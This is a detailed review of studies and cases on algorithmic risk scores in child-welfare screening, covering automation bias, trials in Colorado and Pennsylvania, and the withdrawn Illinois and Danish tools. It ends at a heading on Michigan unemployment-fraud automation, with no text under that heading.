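Sensible triage would produce the better-supported part of the pattern, a fall in departures as open cases increase. Closing high-scoring reports on busy days could also be sensible, since the score reflects little of the current allegation. The researchers acknowledge that a publicized child death might bring many more calls about milder concerns. Staff would then be right to close more of them.

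The strongest argument for opening fewer investigations is that a large number of new ones delays those already open. The earlier draft estimated that a 1 percent rise in open investigations went with a 1.6 percent increase in their average length. In the later draft, which averages over 30 days instead of 7, the increase is under 0.2 percent. If the later estimate is right, closing a report does little to speed up other investigations.

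Outcomes for children would be the best test. The longer draft gives a false-negative rate of 2.28 percent, based on how often the county removed a child within 90 days of closing a report, but it does not compare busy and quiet periods. A higher rate after busy periods would suggest that rationing was leaving children in danger. Even if the rate were the same, a family's chance of investigation would still depend partly on how many other families the county was handling.

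### Why laboratory results differ

Laboratory experiments suggest that people agree with algorithms more when they are under time pressure. According to the longer workload draft, time pressure in experiments by Snyder and colleagues (2022) increased reliance on algorithmic recommendations and made people better at telling strong algorithms from weak ones. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants made estimates from pathology images with help from AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), average reliance rose modestly, from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Each average is based on 280 estimates.

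These results may not conflict with the hotline data, because a heavy workload creates two pressures. A screener with calls waiting has less time to think and can use the score as a quick answer. In Kawakami and colleagues' study, one screener reported usually following the tool more when in a hurry. The other pressure comes from a full caseload, which makes every new investigation harder to staff. People in a laboratory usually face only time pressure, since agreeing with the AI creates no work for a colleague.

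The pressures to decide quickly and to limit investigations conflict when a report has a high score, because following the tool is quick but adds an investigation. Both pressures favor closing a report with a low score. Wrongly low scores may therefore be the greatest danger on a busy day. Nobody has shown that Allegheny's screeners caught such scores as reliably when the hotline was busiest as at other times.

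*Routinized Deference* (2025) argues from national records for 2010 to 2023 that busy staff defer to screening tools. After counties adopted one, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15 percent, and investigations took about a week longer. The number of investigations did not rise. The paper argues that staff under time pressure default to the tool and analyze cases less carefully, but it infers this from the results of investigations, without observing anyone screening a report. Other changes could also reduce confirmed findings, such as sending more families to an alternative response, which makes no finding. Allegheny's own evaluation found that decisions to screen in had become more accurate, so any national pattern does not hold everywhere.

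### Experience and turnover

De-Arteaga and colleagues had warned that newer staff might be worse at catching wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch. They classed another 16 as junior because they had started after the launch and handled at least 300 reports. The remaining 49, whom they called temporary staff, handled a quarter of the reports.

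Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners did. After adjustment for case details, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for juniors and 0.8 for seniors. Going from the lowest score, 1, to the highest, 20, therefore raised it by about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. Temporary staff were no different from seniors, so inexperience alone does not explain the result. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have relied on the score less because they used the tool less often.

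Junior screeners made up for the software fault as well as the more experienced groups did. When the score was too low and the report had no mandatory label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. Results for scores that were too high are less clear. When a senior screener had handled a report with the mandatory label, supervisors were about 5 percentage points less likely to investigate if the score was too high. There was no such drop for reports handled by juniors. Seniors may be better at arguing against a false alarm, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

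Cheng and Chouldechova did not measure decision quality, so these findings do not show that junior staff made worse decisions. Following a sound score more closely could be an improvement. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the difference.

Turnover may affect the number of investigations more than it affects reliance on the tool. Juniors screened in fewer reports than seniors at every score, by about 6 percentage points at a score of 13. If juniors replaced all 11 seniors, who handled 41 percent of reports, and behaved like the existing juniors, an extra point on the score would raise the screen-in rate by an average of about 1.0 percentage points, up from 0.9. But the county would investigate roughly 220 fewer reports a year, without anyone having decided to change policy.

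As staff leave, the county loses people who have screened reports without a score and can compare that with using one. This loss is slower and harder to measure. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, only four of the nine screeners said they had worked without a score. New staff learn about the tool largely from colleagues, whose theories are sometimes wrong. The supervisors, who make the final decisions, had all been in their posts for at least five years, which gives the county some protection while they stay.

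Agencies with high turnover could have new staff assess reports before seeing the score, so that they learn to judge cases themselves. According to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), showing people the AI's answer only after they have made their own decision has reduced overreliance in experiments, but it also slows them down. A short-staffed hotline would have to find the extra time for new staff to work this way.

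### Changing what goes into the tool

Staff who cannot easily reject a tool's output may change its inputs instead. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation at a US child welfare agency where caseworkers enter information about families into several algorithms. When these tools worked badly, caseworkers had to repair the damage to decisions and paperwork on top of their existing workload.

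One of the tools was CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), which scores a child's needs, including mental health. The agency also used it to calculate payments to foster parents, who were paid more for children with higher needs. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) reports that when foster parents thought the rate was too low, caseworkers changed the scores to raise it. Many caseworkers saw this as their only way to use discretion. One supervisor complained that the aim had become to keep foster parents happy, with little or no attention to the child's mental health. Saxena and Guha add that caseworkers learned the practice from senior colleagues, so experienced staff can pass on workarounds as well as good judgment.

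A caseworker who raises the scores may be trying to keep a child in a stable home. But changing the inputs hides the caseworker's disagreement with the tool, which an override would record, and leaves the next caseworker or therapist with a false account of the child's needs. An agency could therefore record almost no overrides even if its staff routinely worked around the software.

Allegheny County's fear of manipulation was therefore reasonable, but hiding the model did not remove the temptation to manipulate the score. One participant in the study by Kawakami and colleagues was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. Allegheny's staff can also override the score, a legitimate way to disagree that caseworkers using CANS felt they lacked. Letting staff override it more easily, without feeling that managers count overrides against them, might prevent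 more manipulation than hiding the model does.

Saxena and Guha also describe a simpler tool that led to better outcomes for families. It supported caseworkers' own decisions within an approach centered on children's trauma. The agency had to invest heavily so that staff could use it properly.

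## Trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania: teams and supervisors given risk scores

Agency records and interviews show how staff use a risk score, but they are poor evidence of what the same staff would have decided without one. Several counties have tested this by giving the score to some teams or supervisors and withholding it from others. The most informative of these experiments used hospital records to track what happened to the children.

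### The Colorado hospital study

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to decide which of the latest reports to investigate. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor, drawn from a pool of roughly 170 staff. Each team's decisions had to be unanimous.

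The team heard the caller's account read aloud, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the report in the tool. For roughly half of the families, the screen showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest score displayed most prominently. For the rest, it showed no score. Consulting the tool was voluntary, but teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

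Like the model that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, this one used mainly family history and did not use the current allegation. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal from home within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent. Staff could already look up nearly all the records the model used. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again, so families in the control group almost never got a score during the trial.

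Grimon and Mills measured harm by hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the child entered the trial. This avoids a weakness of the Allegheny studies, which mostly judged decisions by what the agency did next. Grimon and Mills chose six kinds of visit in advance and averaged them with equal weight into a "harm index". The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

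| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injuries | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Harm index | – | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

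All six outcomes fell, but none of the declines is individually significant at the 5 percent level. The index that combines them is narrowly significant, but the researchers had not specified in advance how they would combine the outcomes. A simpler measure, the number of visits of any of these kinds, fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100). The estimated reduction in injuries has also shrunk between versions of the paper, from 29 percent in earlier versions to 21 percent in the current one.

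The largest effect was on the children who came to most harm. About 1.5 percent of children were in the worst 1 percent of the index without the score, compared with 0.6 percent with it, or about 20 fewer children. This result is statistically strong, but Grimon and Mills did not plan the test in advance. For 11 percent of children in the treatment group, scores were temporarily unavailable when staff tried to look them up. These children did no better than the control group, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing the score.

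The trial is good evidence that the score helped children, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. It found no clear change in removals or repeat reports.

### How a score can help without staff following it

The teams did not investigate more families when they had the score, and they did not become more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. The rate stayed near 30 percent. An invented example shows how a score can still improve decisions. Suppose 20 reports each get a score of 20, and the county has time to investigate six of them, or 30 percent. Without the score, the team picks six reports, two of which involve children in real danger. With it, the team looks harder at all 20 and picks six, four of which involve children in real danger.

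Two of the trial's results fit this account. When teams had seen the score, the children whose reports they closed went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower, so the teams were apparently closing safer cases. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the treatment group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators did not see the score during their normal work, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder.

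Grimon and Mills propose that the score changed what the teams paid attention to. A team that can see a summary of a family's history has less need to piece it together and can concentrate on what is new in the call. To test this, they searched the meeting notes for certain words. Teams with the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody.

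The changes are small, the notes vary widely in quality, and the researchers picked the word lists themselves. Meetings did not become noticeably shorter, so any time saved on history must have gone to other topics. Grimon and Mills also concede that the score may have worked only as a reminder to consider the family's past, whatever number it showed. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that children benefited.

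Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports: those that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes, those whose notes expressed uncertainty, and those about children with a recent worrying hospital visit. For other reports, the estimated effect was close to zero. A county that introduced a score to shorten its meetings might therefore lose much of the benefit, although the trial did not vary how much time teams had.

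### Douglas County: what teams said about the score

In another Colorado trial, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested a similar tool in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills report that the score slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates, but that the trial could not reliably detect effects on children.

One reason was disruption from Covid-19. Another was that the trial randomized by team and day, so a family could have no score at its first report and a score at its next. If half the meetings had scores, a family reported three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of at least one discussion with a score (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875), so the two groups of families would soon look much alike.

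The Douglas trial produced a rarer kind of evidence, a record of what staff said when the score came up. The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, analyzed the transcripts, which cover 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average report, though some took 1 minute and others 40. Only some of the reports came with a score, and the county told teams to look at it after they had reached an initial view.

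The researchers found two reports where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a vague report of physical abuse, then saw the score of 16 and took a second look at the child's cuts. In the other, a team was closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open one. After seeing the score of 20, a caseworker contacted the colleagues handling the open report and suggested a single investigation. Many of the 207 reports had no score, so the rate among those with scores is a little higher than two in 207, but still low.

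Staff paid attention to extreme scores but, as in Allegheny County, found middling ones of little use. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which would have explained what a 12 meant, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Teams in the hospital study did the same.

In the transcripts, no one questioned a score that matched the team's own view. When a score did not match, staff looked for faults in the tool. Some of their reasons were sound, for example that the tool could not account for a recent divorce or an injury described in the call. Others came from mistakes about what data the tool used. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a drunk-driving charge, but the model had no data on parents' criminal records.

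A team that examines the tool only when the two disagree will miss any error that supports the team's first impression. It may also override a sound score for a reason that does not apply. The teams closed one report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, partly because the child was being fed and had soap to wash with. The transcripts cannot show whether they were right.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, and they take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed minds. But the hospital study found no such link either, and it also found better outcomes for children, so the absence of a link doesn't show whether scores changed minds. The conversations are stronger evidence, though they come from the tool's first months, when staff were still getting used to it.

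### Morning meetings with scores, afternoon meetings without

Haim and Vaithianathan used a technical limitation in place of a trial. When the western county they studied introduced its tool in December 2021, the software could show scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They analyzed about 130,000 child records from October 2020 to September 2023.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and more likely to choose the informal track for those they screened in. The effects were modest and faded with time, even as teams consulted the tool more often, so a county that tracked only usage would have missed the decline. They suggest that staff may have learned from the tool or begun to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate.

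The comparison between morning and afternoon teams is weak. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, and the two handled somewhat different reports. Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not tell which earlier meetings had taken place in the morning, so they could not apply the usual remedy of subtracting any difference that existed before the launch.

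Haim and Vaithianathan's results also conflict. They find fewer investigations of low- and medium-risk families when staff used the score, but when they compare reports by whether the score was available, the clearest sign is of more investigations of high-risk families. The study is therefore weak evidence about which families the tool affected.

The same paper also tests the effect of the display, which sorted scores into five colored bands from green to red. Reports just inside the red band were more likely to lead to an investigation than reports just below it, although their predicted risk was almost the same. The color seems to have worked as a recommendation, though the county had deliberately avoided making one. Most of the other boundaries had no such effect, and at one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell.

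### Northampton County: scores for supervisors

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of a score used at a later stage. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score, alongside the usual records, for a randomly chosen group of cases.

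Unlike the Colorado teams, Northampton's staff acted more strongly when the score was high. When staff had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to receive services, while little changed for lower-risk children. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that it widened racial disparities.

In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron says the score is a nudge for supervisors to pay attention to a family, not an instruction to remove a child. The score predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years. If a high score leads to closer scrutiny and then to removal, the prediction will look correct even if the child could have stayed at home safely. An agency that later checked the model against its own removals would overestimate its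 accuracy.

The fall in later reports is better evidence, but it is also hard to interpret. A child in foster care spends less time with the parents whom people might otherwise report, so the extra placements could explain some of the fall. Grimon and Mills regard repeat reports as a noisy measure of harm. In their own trial, hospital visits fell while repeat reports barely changed.

Northampton had previously used its tool differently, according to LehighValleyNews' *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*. Front-line screeners did not see the score. A screener who decided to close a report needed approval from a supervisor, who first ran the file through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file.

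In the trial, high scores drew supervisors' attention to families. Under the earlier arrangement, a Northampton supervisor could skip a file because its score was low, and then could not have caught a wrongly low score the way Allegheny's screeners did. The only other check was the judgment of the screener who had already decided to close the file.

### Why the results might differ

None of these studies tested a default. Staff could disagree with the score without explaining why, whereas Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report. The settings also differed in other ways.

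| Study | Who saw the score | Decision | When they saw it | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five; looking was optional | Whether to investigate | After hearing the report, before discussing it | Under 15 minutes for about three quarters |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Caseworker teams; the county told them to look | Whether to investigate | After reaching an initial view | About 12 minutes on average |
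| Haim and Vaithianathan | A facilitator and up to three caseworkers; the county encouraged them to look | Whether to investigate, and how | During the meeting | About 15 minutes |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors; the score was advisory | Which cases needed closer scrutiny | Alongside the case records | Part of a longer investigation |

The three sets of screening teams had similar amounts of time, so time alone is unlikely to explain why children benefited in one Colorado county while staff in another were mostly indifferent to the score. The order of work is a more likely explanation. A score that arrives before the discussion can shape which questions the team asks, but one that arrives after the team has formed a view can only confirm or contradict it. The Douglas teams had ready explanations for why the score differed from their view.

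This would be awkward for agencies, because having staff judge a case first is also a common way to stop them relying too much on a tool. As a possible compromise, each team member could note a first impression after hearing the report, and the team could then see the score before discussing the case. No county in these studies tried that. The two Colorado trials also differed in too many other ways to prove that the order was the cause.

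Team size may also matter. Most teams in the hospital study had four to six members, and some racial and other disparities narrowed more in larger teams. The reduction in harm did not clearly depend on team size, and the county did not assign team sizes at random. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that group discussion makes automation bias less likely. The Douglas transcripts suggest that discussion can also help colleagues persuade each other to disregard a score they find uncomfortable.

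The studies provide little evidence about heavy workloads. Grimon and Mills excluded 544 children whose reports went to an overflow meeting, because staff there did not consult the tool. Their results therefore describe teams that had time to meet, and the staff under most pressure may benefit less from a score or never look at it.

### Did oversight work, or was the score useful?

Each experiment measured what the score adds to human judgment by comparing staff who had a score with staff who did not. Measuring what staff contribute beyond the score would require another group of families for whom the tool alone determined the decision. That was impossible in Colorado because the law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history.

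Grimon and Mills estimated the missing result instead. They took the control group, ranked the children by score and supposed that the tool would investigate the top 30 percent. Where staff had made the same choice, the child's outcome was already known. Where staff had investigated and the tool would not have, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favors the tool. For children whom only the tool would have investigated, they estimated harm as

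estimated harm = max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the harm the child actually suffered, *R* is an assumed benefit from investigation and *H* is the lowest possible value of the index. They then repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*.

Staff with the score did slightly better than this generous version of the tool for any realistic benefit, but the difference was within the margin of error. The tool alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them. The trial therefore supports keeping people in charge more strongly on fairness than on safety, where it shows only that staff probably did no worse than the tool.

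The trial's closest measure of overrides is the harm to children who scored 20 but whose reports the team closed. Their later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, compared with about 0.1 when they had it. Teams closed about as many high-scoring reports either way, but with the score they chose better which ones to close. The difference in harm has a p-value of 0.070, so it could be due to chance. These scores also had no known errors, so Allegheny's software fault remains the better test of whether staff notice when a tool is wrong.

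Staff who review an algorithm's scores can also need correcting, and here the scores seem to have corrected some of their decisions. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, that gap almost disappeared. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups behind this comparison.

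The researchers disagree about whether agencies should push staff to follow the score more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan found that their model predicted removals better than screening decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-scoring report by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Grimon and Mills see little to gain from such a rule because, when teams in their trial had the score, the high-scoring children whose reports they closed came to little more harm than average.

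The hospital evidence is the better guide because a screening decision is not meant to forecast removal. A team may be right to close a report about a high-risk family that already has a caseworker. But the argument against a default depends on teams discussing each report, so it might not hold for a lone screener with a queue of calls.

### Federal funding in 2026

Few agencies use these tools so far. According to StateScoop, 21 state and local agencies attended a federal roundtable on the subject, and only four came from states where counties were using predictive risk models. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) now wants to expand county-tested tools to whole states.

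ACF offered $6 million through its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), with ten expected awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each and applications due by July 13. Grimon and Mills put the cost of their county's tool at about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, so the awards would leave money for staff training or an evaluation.

ACF had set out its general position in an issue brief in March 2026. According to the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank that favors these tools, ACF repeatedly says in the brief that the tools should support professional judgment and not replace it, and calls for transparency and strong oversight.

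That principle fits every arrangement in these studies, even those that work very differently. ACF hopes the tools will identify both children in urgent danger and low-risk families whom agencies can safely divert from the system. The Colorado hospital study supports giving a score to a team that reads and discusses every report, but not using a low score to decide which reports nobody needs to read. Yet a supervisor who closed low-scoring files without opening them, as Northampton once allowed, would still formally be making the decision.

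## Illinois and Denmark: child-risk tools that were withdrawn

In 2017, Illinois dropped a tool that had rated thousands of children as almost certain to die or suffer serious injury. In 2022, a Danish research project abandoned its plan to test a child-risk model on real cases. Caseworkers had doubts about both tools, but journalists and researchers found the main faults by examining many scores at once or the formula behind them.

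### Thousands of alerts in Illinois

George Sheldon became director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) in 2015, after a series of child deaths, and made a program called Rapid Safety Feedback central to the agency's reforms. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the program. Jackson and Marx (2017) reported in the *Chicago Tribune* that it searched DCFS files and gave each child named in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100. DCFS publicly described the score as the child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years.

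The *Tribune* obtained the agency's data and found more than 4,100 children to whom the tool gave a 90 percent or higher probability of death or serious injury, including 369 at 100 percent, according to Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017). If these probabilities had been accurate, DCFS should have expected at least 3,690 of them to die or be seriously injured.

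Eckerd Connects replied that the scores actually showed how closely a child's case matched the cases of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. The company conceded that the DCFS portal had described the scores confusingly and said it had corrected the wording.

When serious harm is rare, a child who is a close match may still be unlikely to come to harm. Suppose that 150 of 150,000 children come to serious harm, and that a tool flags 4,100 children, including 60 of the 150. These numbers are invented, apart from the 4,100 flags and the rough total of children. A flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to come to harm, so the tool is informative. Yet more than 98 percent of its flags are false, and it misses 90 of the children who come to harm. A caseworker who received 20 alerts would have about a three in four chance that none of those children came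 to harm, and might reasonably conclude that the tool was worthless.

Eckerd intended the scores for experienced staff trained on the model, who would review each flagged case and work with the caseworker to make sure the child was safe. In Illinois, the alerts went to front-line caseworkers without that training, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). Caseworkers said the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed them.

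In its defense, Eckerd pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the cases it had analyzed over two years. But how many alerts staff can review depends on their available hours, as in the capacity sum in the first section. Spread evenly over two years, 4,100 alerts is about 39 a week. If a careful review took three hours, 15 trained reviewers would each need about eight hours a week, which is manageable. Caseworkers with full caseloads and no time set aside would have struggled with the same work, and they could hardly postpone an alert that seemed to predict a child's death.

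### The deaths the tool missed

Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, died in April 2017 after at least ten DCFS abuse investigations. Itachi Boyle, aged 22 months, died a month later, after eight investigations. Neither child had received a high-risk score. Both families were getting "intact family" services, which support parents while the child stays at home.

Two missed deaths do not prove a tool useless, since even the informative tool in the example above misses most of the children who come to harm. A fairer test would count serious injuries among all children, flagged and unflagged. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) provides some broader evidence against the program, citing a study that found it did not reduce later maltreatment.

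These two scores were still surprising, because risk models usually pick up a history of repeated investigations. Faulty records may explain them. Route Fifty reports that data entry errors, missing information and rules requiring DCFS to erase "unfounded" allegations made the program's data unreliable. A reviewer who knew about ten investigations could have recognized that a low score was wrong, but staff were responding to alerts, and low scores did not trigger them.

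Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the program in December 2017, telling the *Tribune* that it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The Chronicle of Social Change also mentions the volume of alerts and the contract, which Sheldon had awarded without competitive bids. Eckerd defended its model and blamed errors in the agency's data. DCFS seems to have accepted part of this criticism. According to the Associated Press (2017), it set out to change how it indexes and links investigations, and considered asking for a change in the law to let it keep records of unproven allegations.

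Walker kept Eckerd's training in case analysis. Fifteen staff and three supervisors used it to review the roughly 2,700 families receiving intact family services, about 180 for each of the 15 staff. That is a lot to review, but both of the children who died had been in this group, and the team could open a file without an alert.

### How the Danish model scored children

Danish municipalities must make a first assessment of every report of concern about a child within 24 hours. Reports rose by 41.8 percent between 2015 and 2019, to 138,088. A Danish research team, inspired by Allegheny County's tool, built a model to help caseworkers assess them. From November 2018 to February 2019, social workers in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tried it on 208 cases.

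Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the model after obtaining its formula through a freedom of information request. The developers had started with almost 300 facts and kept nine, covering the child's age, recent reports, the type of report, and earlier interventions and placements. For a child with no earlier interventions or placements, the formula simplifies to

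raw score = −0.035 + 0.0112 × *age* + 0.044 × *n* + *t*

where *n* is the number of reports in the past 90 days. The last term, *t*, is 0.102 for a report of a parent's substance abuse, 0.148 for physical or sexual abuse, 0.060 for a crime by the child and 0 for anything else. The tool then converted the raw score to a scale from 1 to 10, with a tenth of predictions at each step.

Under this formula, being 13 years older raises a child's raw score about as much as a new report that a parent abuses drugs or alcohol. Such a report adds 0.044 for the report and 0.102 for its type. The first three rows below come from the audit, and the fourth uses the same weights.

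| Child | Raw score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, no reports | 0.155 | 8 |
| Aged 12, one report of skipping school | 0.143 | 7 |
| Newborn, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 0.111 | 6 |
| Aged 17, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 0.301 | 10 |

The 17-year-old with no reports is hypothetical, because the tool was built to score children only after someone had reported a concern. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. With the same report, a newborn scores 6 and a teenager scores 10, although the newborn depends far more on the parent. The real gap may have been wider, because the auditors counted the new report in *n*, but the model's documentation defines *n* as the number of prior reports. Excluding the new report would reduce the newborn's score to 4.

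Hansen and colleagues found no research suggesting that being older raises a child's risk of maltreatment. They think the model learned the pattern from official activity, since Danish authorities receive more reports about older children and place more of them in care. Very young children also cannot tell anyone what is happening to them. The weight on age may therefore have helped predict what the authorities would do, while still being misleading about which children were in danger.

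### Other faults in the data and evaluation

The developers counted a child as maltreated if a placement outside the home, a severe new report or a preventive measure followed within 180 days. Preventive measures in Danish law range from placement to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club, and the documentation does not show which ones the developers included. Poorer municipalities use more preventive measures, so the model may have scored poor families higher for receiving help that richer families buy privately.

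The auditors also object that the developers standardized the variables before splitting the data into training and test sets, which lets information from the test set leak into training. This is a mistake, but it probably did little damage, because with about 120,000 reports, the averages used to standardize the data would have been almost the same if computed from the training set alone.

The lack of published results is a more serious problem. The documents gave an area under the curve of about 75 percent for an earlier version but no evaluation of the piloted one. The developers declined to share their code or evaluation results. Without these or the training data, the auditors could show how the formula behaved but not how often its scores were wrong.

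The scale could also mislead. A 10 meant that a child was in the top tenth of predictions, which began at a raw score of only 0.237. The tool was designed to spread children evenly from 1 to 10, but social workers gave about half of the pilot cases a 5, 6 or 7. Many children's scores from the tool and the social workers would therefore have differed even if both had ranked the children in the same order.

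### What caseworkers could detect

Social workers in the pilot rated each case themselves, then saw the tool's score and could revise their rating, which they did in 21 percent of cases. The audit describes two cases in detail. In one, the social worker gave a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect a 9 and kept that rating after seeing the tool's score of 1. In the other, the social worker gave a 16-year-old reported for a crime a 4 and raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10.

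Nobody knows which ratings were right, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But the cases resemble the findings from Allegheny County, where staff were good at noticing danger that a score had understated, though there was weaker evidence that they resisted overstated scores. Both Danish scores also reflected the weight the tool gave to age. The auditors worked out that the two-year-old's score must have come from age alone, since any recorded history would have raised it to at least 2.

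The social worker in that case could see that the score did not fit the report. This was a *case-level error*, which a careful reviewer can find in a single file. The excessive weight on age was an *aggregate error*, which shows up only when someone compares many cases or examines the formula. A social worker who sees a 10 for a troubled 16-year-old has no reason to find it odd. To discover the problem, the worker would need to know what score a younger child with the same history would get, and the case file does not include that information.

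An aggregate error can give individual children wrong scores at the extremes of the scale, as it did for the two-year-old. But staff who correct an extreme score may take it for a one-off, and they are unlikely to notice the many scores that are only two or three points off. Similarly, a caseworker in Illinois could doubt a 95 percent risk for one child but could not disprove it. Adding up the probabilities for all 4,100 children would have shown that something was wrong.

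The choice of outcome can cause an aggregate error too. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national model, built on data about 3.9 million children, that predicted entry into programs that separate children from their families. The auditors found that this outcome had been chosen because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering such a program. Staff would not find this fault by checking every input against the file.

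### The developers' reply

The Danish developers call age the most important issue they identified in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling* (Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues, 2024). Their new version ranks each child only against others of the same age, which removes the age gap in scores. But teenagers enter care more often, so a score of 10 now probably means a higher chance of placement for a teenager than for a toddler, and social workers would need to know that.

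The new model predicts only placement outside the home and has an area under the curve of about 86 percent. High scores are also associated with other signs of harm, such as fractures and absence from school, even among children who were not later placed. Villumsen and colleagues planned to show social workers every input and which ones most affected the score. That would help them spot errors in a single case, such as a missing report, but one child's inputs would not reveal a bias across thousands of children.

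The developers also found a pattern in human decisions that a social worker deciding one case at a time could not have seen. Among children with similar risk scores, those from better-off families were much less likely to enter care. This may be an error that reflects bias, or better-off families may have relatives and money that make it safer for a child to stay at home.

### Why the Danish projects stopped

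*Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, by Ratner and Schrøder, covers all four Danish attempts to build such tools between 2017 and 2022 and draws on 39 interviews. They report that a magazine found the age bias in the decision-support model with the help of a science student. The first pilot used reports that staff had already decided on, and the team planned further tests on live cases. In 2021, a legal scholar objected that the model collected the same data on everyone, whereas the law requires staff to consider what information they need about each child.

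The researchers ended the tests because of legal doubts, although the age bias had also damaged the project's reputation. The state attorney maintained that the tests were legal, but the researchers decided that the legal basis was too weak and expected more public criticism if they went ahead. In June 2022 they announced that they no longer intended to test the tool on actual cases, according to a notice on TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Konsekvensanalyse vedr. databeskyttelse* (2022), the project's data protection assessment. They held workshops with artificial cases instead.

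The municipality of Gladsaxe had already dropped a more ambitious plan to combine data such as parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments to find at-risk children before anyone reported them. It abandoned the work after a public outcry over surveillance and never finished the model.

Two other municipalities tried simpler software that picked out urgent reports in an email inbox. The software's mistakes are case-level errors, because anyone who reads an email can judge whether it is urgent. One municipality asked experienced caseworkers to check the software closely for three months, but they treated it as a basic search function and gave little of the expected feedback. The software later began to mark emails incorrectly, and the team stopped using it.

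In the other municipality, which received about 7,000 reports a year, caseworkers set their own priorities first and saw the software's labels only at weekly meetings. Ratner and Schrøder report that the municipality's evaluation found that the software's accuracy was low and that caseworkers had little trust in it. Because the labels came after the decisions, the municipality could learn this without a wrong label delaying help for a child.

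## Michigan: automated findings of unemployment fraud

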